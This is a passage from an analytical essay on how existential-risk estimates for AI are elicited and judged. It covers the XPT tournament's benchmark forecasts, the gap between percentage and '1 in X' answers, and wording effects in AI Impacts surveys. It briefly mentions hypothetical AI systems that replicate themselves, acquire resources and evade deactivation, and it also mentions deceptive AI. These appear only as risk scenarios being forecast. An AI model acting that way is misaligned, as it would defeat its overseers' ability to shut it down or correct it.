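Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate signals commitment to the cause in some circles. Both reasons are plausible, though neither can be used to estimate the size of the bias. Their third argument is weaker. They say that a forecaster who is unsure of her estimate should report the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to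 something that happens. But the score rewards her for reporting the mean, as their footnote explains. If she thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 0.5%, which is her overall probability and not an exaggeration.

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. On that view, people can have a probability for anything, including events with no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, so this objection doesn't refute them. They deny that a government may impose burdens on people because of a number nobody can justify to those people.

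More seriously, governments can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.1% of the harm the catastrophe would do. On expected harm alone, it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it because all estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor also make their own probability judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

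They would reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That works as long as such policies are enough. If the risk were really 10%, they might not be enough, and choosing only those policies would then be a serious mistake.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence but thinks experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available. He recommends that policymakers also use ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

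Even Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects. Such milestones are neither unique nor especially rare, so a good record of predicting them is some reason to trust a forecaster's next prediction.

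## How AI experts' forecasts have turned out

Some people who have estimated the risk of extinction also have a track record of forecasting AI milestones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

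By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its September 2025 assessment, compares accuracy in standard deviations of the participants' scores. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among these groups, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation.

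Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Losing to these algorithms doesn't show that the forecasters' small probabilities were too high. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is about 60%, and if none does, an algorithm that always gives 0% outscores a forecaster who correctly gives 5% every time.

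### The AI questions

AI progress surprised both groups. Language models scored well above expectations on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. According to Semafor's *Google, OpenAI models achieve unprecedented results at math competition* (2025), roughly the top 10% of contestants get gold, and some of them still beat Google's model.

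The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, yet the two groups tied overall on accuracy. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups underestimated progress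 in AI and overestimated it in green technology, and the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both areas.

### Forecasts made since then

AI experts had underestimated benchmark progress before, in forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters forecast scores that were too low on benchmarks such as MATH, where the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still forecast too low. The researchers may have learned from the first year's results, although the superforecasters could have learned from them too.

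FRI now runs a monthly survey that asks a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers to quantify their beliefs about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Few of the panel's forecasts have come due, but AI systems have already exceeded some of them. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

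The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one, for a total of three between them. Each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points, and five out of 15 is statistically compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the question asks for the best score rather than a long-run rate.

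In spring 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

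In the same survey, superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group about AI capabilities, gave a median date of 2028 for an eight-hour horizon, while the experts gave 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They had underestimated AI more than the experts in the XPT, so they may have been correcting an earlier mistake.

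Other forecasters did better on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the scores AI systems reached:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

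The FrontierMath forecast was impressive because, when the forecasters made it, the best score was only 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model. People who follow AI closely can therefore anticipate rapid progress, at least a year ahead.

Some forecasts are hard to score because people disagree about whether the event has happened. FRI also asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In July 2026, the institute suggested that AI systems had drawn level, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, reports an objection from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The human scores all came from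 one round of forecasts in July 2024, so the institute had compared new AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. A panelist who predicted that AI would pull ahead in 2028 could look much too cautious or still have a chance of being right, depending on whether the scorer accepts that comparison.

### The opposite of what compression predicts

If compression were the main problem with these forecasts, small probabilities for AI progress should have been too high. Suppose an analyst in 2022 had assumed that experts compressed their answers with a slope γ of 0.5 and a crossover point of 50%. He would have corrected their 8.6% for Olympiad gold to 0.9% by doubling its log odds from −2.36 to −4.73. The same correction would have turned the superforecasters' 2.3% into 0.06%. AI went on to win gold, so both corrected forecasts would have scored worse than the originals.

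The experts' answers may still have been compressed. An expert who believed that gold had a 1% chance might have hedged and stated 8.6%, and no one can tell from the outcome whether she did.

The climate forecasts suggest that the error depended on the subject, so it would also be a mistake to replace compression with the opposite rule, that people state small probabilities too low. A median forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks has a 50% chance of being exceeded. A distortion curve with its crossover at 50% would leave that probability unchanged, so it can't explain why the same people's medians were too optimistic about hydrogen. A simpler explanation is that they misjudged how fast each technology would improve.

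An outcome above the median forecast is also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see outcomes exceed her median half the time. The 14% median for LiveCodeBench Pro doesn't show whether the typical expert gave a score of 33% or more a 2% chance or a 30% chance, and only the 2% would have been a bad forecast. The Olympiad result is more informative because the experts gave a probability for the event itself.

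### Four outcomes with one cause

If the four XPT outcomes were independent, they would be very strong evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were too low. The chance of all four happening would be 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086, or about 0.2%, if the experts' probabilities were correct, and about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000, if the superforecasters' were.

But the outcomes weren't independent, since faster progress in language models raises scores in both mathematics and reading. At the other extreme, any world with fast enough progress for Olympiad gold would also produce the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four outcomes would then equal the chance of gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. By the experts' probabilities, the combined result would have had about a 1-in-12 chance instead of 1 in 500. The actual dependence lies between these extremes,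 so the results count against the superforecasters' probabilities more than the experts', but they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Four related forecasts, each at a different probability, are far too few for a calibration curve. Adding the other 34 resolved questions would not help, because the curve would then combine forecasts on carbon capture and nuclear weapons, which erred in opposite directions.

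Questions that resolve early can also give a biased picture. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so fast progress settled it sooner than slow progress would have. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2025. On average, AI systems will reach two of them by then. An analyst who counts only the milestones reached will see two events that forecasters called unlikely, and will miss the 18 that they also called unlikely and that did not happen. Readers who remember only the Olympiad question make the same mistake. FRI's overall scores avoid the extreme form of it because its 38 questions include many events that did not happen.

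### From capabilities to catastrophe

The experts, who were less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters, were also more worried about the future. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the experts were more pessimistic especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The benchmark results since then do not necessarily settle the argument in the experts' favour.

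Benchmark results only partly settle disagreements about extinction risk, because the risk depends on more than how capable AI becomes. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 40% chance that AI would surpass humans this century, and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. Her overall estimate was 0.4%. If she becomes certain after the Olympiad result that AI will surpass humans, her estimate rises to 1%, and further benchmark results can't raise it more unless they also change her view of what such AI would do. An expert who thinks superhuman AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction would still disagree with her by a factor of ten.

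Faster progress could also change that second judgement. It leaves less time to learn how to control advanced systems, which might raise the risk. Experience with capable systems could also show that they are easier or harder to control than expected. These are separate arguments, and the forecasters' errors about test scores aren't enough to settle them.

Forecasts of AI milestones and forecasts of extinction can also be wrong in different ways. Someone who expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030 was wrong only about the date, but an extinction that someone gives a 5% chance may never happen. A tendency to predict milestones too late could therefore make an estimate for extinction by 2030 too low without affecting an estimate for extinction at any time.

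The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts held different views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI says short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

Forecasting skill may matter for estimating catastrophe even if the measured correlation is near zero, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, and luck in the short-run scores halves the observed correlation to 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the threshold for statistical significance, so a study of this size would miss the relationship about half the time. Even a clear correlation would show only whether better forecasters give higher or lower estimates of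 risk, not how often catastrophes follow those estimates.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't.

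## Percentages compared with "1 in X" answers

The XPT's experts and superforecasters stated their probabilities as percentages, as did 912 college graduates in a public survey FRI ran as part of the same project. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

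FRI then questioned people from the same sample again, using the 1-in-X format. The follow-up survey began with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to give their own "1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100.

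| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median in the 1-in-X format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This is the gap of nearly six orders of magnitude that Grace and colleagues mention. But the ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. As with the lethality of maladies, changing the question affected relative estimates much less than absolute ones.

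The 5% figure has appeared in more than one sample. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, found median estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, and the respondents were fairly confident in their answers. Asking for percentages therefore seems to produce repeatable results, but a biased format would also produce the same result each time.

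### Three changes at once

The follow-up survey differed from the original in answer format, examples and timing, and any of these differences could have lowered the estimates.

The format matters because most percentages people see, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, lie between 1 and 99, so 1% can feel like the smallest possible answer. In the 1-in-X format, a respondent can make the risk ten times smaller by adding a zero to X. People also tend to see such ratios used for very unlikely events, like winning the lottery.

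Some of the difference may come from trouble with the notation itself. *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, by Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, reports five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. The conversions were biased, even though participants had no opinion to express and only had to preserve a quantity.

Respondents may have learned from the examples how rare some familiar dangers are. A 1-in-20 chance of extinction looks enormous next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Respondents may also have taken the examples as a hint about the kind of answer the researchers expected. Anyone who felt that extinction was less likely than a random newborn becoming president had to write a number above 10 million, and at least half of the respondents did.

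Timing could matter because the respondents had already answered questions about the subject. Some may have thought about it in the meantime, and others may have taken the second survey as a sign that their first answers were wrong.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new respondents to four groups and questioning them all on the same day. The table shows the median probability of total extinction that each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole effect.

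| Group | Format explains it | Examples explain it | Timing explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Percentage, ten examples | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 5% |
| 1 in X, no examples | 1 in 15 million | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in X, ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million | 5% |

The second group would see the examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. If all four groups answered about 5%, the researchers could confirm the role of timing by asking the first group exactly the same question again later. The real result would probably be a mixture, and the examples might matter more in one format than in the other.

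Testing two more groups could show whether the examples inform people or merely anchor them. These groups would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of death in a car accident (about 1 in 100). If people's answers follow whichever examples they see beforehand, we can't conclude that the original ten examples revealed what people really believed.

### Would experts' answers fall too?

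Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued about the result. One critic called it strong evidence of anchoring and asked whether experts' high estimates of AI risk were just an artefact of the percentage format. On this view, many people believe extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and pick a number that feels extremely low in whatever format they are given. A median of 2% or 3% among AI experts might then have been 1 in 50,000 if someone had asked for odds.

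An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which hadn't given this kind of framing much attention when it designed the tournament. But the employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views that the format was less likely to influence, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

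The critic agreed with both points but asked how much smaller the effect would be. If switching to odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, both groups would have been less affected by the format than the public was, as the employee predicted. Yet the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. The danger would look negligible compared with the published figures, and the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

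Prior views give experts less protection from format effects than they seem to, because experts may have formed those views in percentages. According to FRI's report, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, whose members often exchange such estimates, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also gave participants earlier expert estimates where they existed. Someone who has said "5%" for years would probably write "1 in 20" if asked for a "1 in X" answer. Her consistency would show that she has a settled number, but the percentage format could still have influenced her original choice.

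However, the tournament's participants had far more opportunity than respondents to a public survey to notice an answer that didn't reflect their beliefs. Hadshar, in an account written jointly with FRI, describes four stages of deliberation over the tournament's four months. A survey respondent may spend less than a minute on a question.

No published study appears to have asked AI experts or superforecasters about extinction in both formats. FRI had a project on forecasting low probabilities under way when the employee replied. Its monthly expert survey also included tests of framing, according to one of the survey's authors, who wrote in late 2025 that results would follow. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," and added that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low (Rodriguez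 and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The missing experiment wouldn't need many experts. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that a typical answer is a hundred times higher or lower than the geometric mean. With 50 experts randomly assigned to each format, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 2 × √(2/50), or 0.4 orders of magnitude. A thirtyfold drop is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or nearly four standard errors, so it would be easy to detect. A drop as large as the public's would be obvious with a handful of people in each group.

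### Very small percentages in the tournament

The XPT data do answer one part of the critic's case, which is that people who think in percentages rarely go far below 1%. Participants estimated the probability of extinction by AI for three dates, and these were the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
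| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, but some individual answers were much lower. AI experts' near-term estimates ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as titotal shows on a log scale. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

A few participants gave a probability of exactly 0, which cannot be shown on a log scale. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted 7 forecasters out of 163 who gave this answer for extinction by AI, six of them superforecasters. They may have thought it impossible, or they may have rounded down a probability they considered negligible.

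The AI experts' answers for 2100 were much closer together. Apart from two outliers, they ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Not knowing that decimals were allowed can't explain this clustering, because the experts answered for all three dates, and someone who gave 0.02% for 2030 knew that small percentages were allowed when she gave 3% for 2100. But people can know that a very small number is allowed without thinking of it. A deadline a few years away gives them an obvious reason to answer low, while "by 2100" leaves them to decide how low to go. The critic could therefore still be right about the long-run estimates, which people quote most often.

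The public gave very small percentages for extinction by 2030, with a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The probability of extinction by 2100 must be at least as high, since it includes extinction by 2030. Yet in the follow-up survey, which used the 1-in-X format, the median for 2100 was 1 in 30 million, about 300 times lower than the earlier median for 2030. The format must therefore also have changed the answers of people who were willing to write decimals.

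A later FRI project gives some support to the claim that practised forecasters can handle small percentages. According to Karger, it brought together 22 people, either concerned or sceptical about AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. The sceptics said their estimate would rise to 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They thought there was about a 1% chance of such a conclusion by 2030.

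The sceptics' percentages are consistent with each other. A 1% chance of that finding, times a 1% risk if it came, contributes 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of their 0.1% total. People who merely wrote down small-looking numbers could easily have contradicted themselves. The answer format alone can't explain the gap between the groups either, since both used percentages. But this consistency doesn't show that the sceptics would have answered 1 in 1,000, or the concerned group 1 in 4, if asked to fill in the blank in "1 in __".

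### Which answers are closer to the truth?

For extinction from any cause, the median 1-in-X answer of 1 in 15 million is probably too low, though it may look more thoughtful because the respondents had seen how rare some other dangers are. People who study such risks commonly put the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity this century at around one in a million. The chance of extinction from any cause must be at least as high, so if that estimate is roughly right, the median respondent understated it at least fifteenfold, even before counting war, disease or AI. This argument doesn't rule out the answer of 1 in 30 million for AI alone, because the asteroid risk isn't part of that figure.

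The 5% could still be much too high. On a log scale, the midpoint between 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 1 in 17,000, so the percentage is the closer answer only if the true risk is higher than that. The superforecasters' 1% doesn't settle which answer is closer, because they also stated it as a percentage and it may have the same bias.

An older experiment gives a reason to distrust very large odds. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what the odds were that they had chosen correctly. Participants gave odds of 100 to 1 or more about a quarter of the time. If those odds had been right, fewer than one in 100 of these answers would have been wrong, but about one in eight was, so odds of 7 to 1 would have been appropriate. In related experiments, participants were willing to stake money on their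 confidence.

If people are as careless about the number of zeros when they estimate extinction risk, an answer of 1 in 15 million expresses far more certainty of survival than is justified. The comparison is weaker because participants in the 1977 experiments were also overconfident when they answered in probabilities, so the odds format can't be the whole explanation. They were also judging their own knowledge, and people can make different errors about that than about rare events.

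Participants in the 1978 study of causes of death could also write numbers as large as they liked. But they were judging how much more common one cause was than another, and they greatly understated the largest ratios. Open-ended answers can therefore be too extreme or not extreme enough, depending on what people are judging.

Neither study compares percentages with 1-in-X answers for rare events whose frequency is known. Researchers could add such a comparison to the four-group experiment by asking about, say, a person's annual chance of dying in a flood or a plane crash. They would learn which format brings people closer to the statistics, and how much the examples help. The more accurate format would be the better choice for questions about extinction only if people make similar errors about a danger with no statistics.

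### What a reader makes of "1 in 20"

The format also affects how people read other people's probabilities. Readers generally see a risk of "5%" as smaller than one of "1 in 20 people", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). The review suggests using frequencies for risks below 1%, because percentages would need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" ratios with different denominators. A reader comparing 1 in 15 million with 1 in 30 million has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk.

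*"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) tested whether "1 in X" makes people overestimate a risk or whether other formats make them underestimate it. The researchers recruited 975 people online for five experiments and asked them to imagine trips abroad. For a trip to Kenya, one group read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 13, and the other read the same risk as 7 in 91. Three more trips involved Ebola, flu and Lyme disease, with risks between 1.2% and 33%. Participants rated each risk in words or on a numerical scale, without calculating it, and said how likely they were to cancel.

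On the numerical scales, people who read "1 in X" overestimated the risks by an average of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for people who read the other ratios. This small difference was statistically significant in only one of the four experiments that used numerical scales, but it was significant when the four were taken together. The effect was about three times as large when people rated the risk in words. People who read "1 in X" were also slightly more inclined to cancel their trips.

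Other experiments have found that people see 10 in 100 as a greater risk than 1 in 10 because they pay too much attention to the first number, which seems to contradict the 1-in-X effect. Sirota and colleagues point out that in those experiments people typically compare two ratios side by side. The 1-in-X effect appears when people judge the size of a single ratio, which is closer to what they do when reading a headline about AI risk.

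The effect on readers suggests a reason why respondents might answer lower in the 1-in-X format. If 1 in 1,000 feels more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants a number that feels extremely small has to choose a smaller probability when she fills in X. But the effect that Sirota and colleagues measured is far too weak to account for the survey result. The four risks averaged about 14%, so the two groups put them at roughly 20% and 18%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 1.2. The public's answers about extinction differed by a factor of 750,000. (The experiments also compared "1 in X" with other ratios rather than with percentages, and none of the risks was below 1%.)

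More numerate participants overestimated the risks less in general, but the 1-in-X effect was about as large for them as for everyone else. This is a reason for caution about the FRI employee's argument that superforecasters' fluency protects them, although reading a ratio and producing one are different tasks.

A journalist who rewrites an expert's "5%" as "1 in 20" may therefore make readers more worried without changing the estimate. The 2023 review recommends giving the same number in several formats, such as saying that a treatment has a 5% success rate and that it will work for five out of every 100 people. This is harder with extinction because there is only one humanity. "Five out of 100" would have to refer to imagined futures, and readers who find that puzzling may learn little from the second format.

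## Answer categories and question wording in surveys of AI researchers

The outcomes a survey lists can also shift estimates. Answers tend to drift toward an equal split over the listed categories, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005) demonstrated it in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes eliciting probabilities, showed it too.

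A simple version of this account fits in one line:

stated probability = k × 1/n + (1 − k) × belief

Here n is the number of categories, and k is the weight on the equal split. Suppose a researcher believes that extinction has a 1% chance, and her k is 0.2. If the question offers only extinction and survival, she states 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%. If extinction is one of five outcomes, she states 4.8%, and if it is one of ten, 2.8%. The formula leaves a belief of 1/n unchanged, so the crossover point depends on how many categories the survey lists.

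It is hard to guess how large k would be for AI researchers on a question about extinction. They know a great deal about how AI systems work, which should weaken the effect, but they don't know how often a new technology ends a civilisation.

### Five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad"

AI Impacts asks participants to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so an equal split would put 20% on each.

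The median probability for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 5%, so most of the 2,704 respondents were far from an equal split. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten gave this outcome at least 25%. Partition dependence can't have affected everyone equally. If k, the weight on an equal split, were 0.25, even someone who believed the chance was zero would have answered 5%, and 42% of the researchers gave less than that.

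The same people also answered a direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That question has only two possible outcomes, so an equal split would be 50%, and partition dependence should produce higher answers. The means in the table fit this prediction. The last two columns show what k and the average belief would have to be if partition dependence explained the whole gap. (The direct question had several versions, and the table uses the most general one.)

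| Year | Mean, five outcomes | Mean, direct question | Implied k | Implied average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 15.7% | 0.06 | 13.6% |
| 2023 | 9% | 16.2% | 0.24 | 5.5% |

The gap in 2023 is surprising because the five-outcome question should, if anything, draw higher answers. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and participants had to assume that very capable machines will exist. Partition dependence could explain why the direct question drew higher answers, but the number of categories was the same in both years, so it does not obviously explain why k would quadruple. The medians were also 5% for both questions in both years. Correcting the direct estimates with the 2023 figures would cut the mean from 16.2% to 5.5%, while the 2022 figures would cut it by only two points.

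AI Impacts could measure partition dependence properly by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two versions of the question. The first would list the usual five outcomes. The second would list seven, splitting "extremely bad" into human extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes. Spreading probability equally across the listed outcomes would give "extremely bad" 20% in the first version and its three parts a total of 43% in the second. If partition dependence matters, the three answers in the second version should therefore add up to more than the single answer in the first.

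### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three direct questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third added a 100-year limit to the first question.

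| Version | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Inability to control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Human inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people might also keep control of a system and use it to kill. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its median estimate was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered each version, so no individual respondent gave contradictory answers. In 2022, the means differed by 4.8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7, so the difference could have been due to chance. In 2023, when the sample was larger, they differed by 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, which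 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

One explanation, from support theory, is that an event seems more probable when the question names a cause, because people can imagine it more easily. Some respondents may also have read the narrower question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that people will lose control, and a 25% chance of extinction if they do. Her answer to the intended question would be 10%, but under the other reading it would be 25%. A survey team could distinguish between these explanations by asking a few respondents to describe in their own words what they had estimated.

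Katja Grace combines the three versions of the question to defend the headline result. AI Impacts argues that if one random group sees at least a 5% chance of extinction within a century, researchers as a whole presumably see at least a 5% chance over all time. The same reasoning applied to the narrower question would put the general median at 10% or more, but respondents who got the general question gave 5%. The finding that the median is at least 5% therefore holds across these wordings, but whether it is 5% or 10% depends on the wording.

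Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean by about a tenth and left the median at 5%. Such a small change is reasonable if respondents expected the danger to come soon, and the 2023 survey's combined forecast put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence being feasible by 2047. But respondents who ignored the time limit would have produced much the same result.

In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median for the general version rose to 10%. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The mean across all three versions was 18.2%, based on answers from 1,489 people. The comparable mean for 2023, with groups weighted by size, is 16.6%. Of the 2024 respondents, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or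 more.

News reports often omit the distinction between versions. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the 10% median with the figure of 1,489 respondents, although the median is for the general question and the respondent count covers all three questions. A reader who compares that median with the 10% for the narrower question in 2022 would conclude that nothing had changed, when the general question's median had doubled.

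Answers vary much less between versions of the question than between people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. A change of wording that moves the typical answer by a few points can't explain why one researcher says 1% and another says 50%.

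Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The answers probably reflect published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk's prompt also listed four causes of catastrophe, with examples such as AI-enabled bioterrorism and deceptive AI systems, which the human respondents had not seen alongside the question. Survey teams sometimes test questions on language models, but here the models' answers would not have shown most of the disagreement among researchers.

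### Probabilities for given years and years for given probabilities

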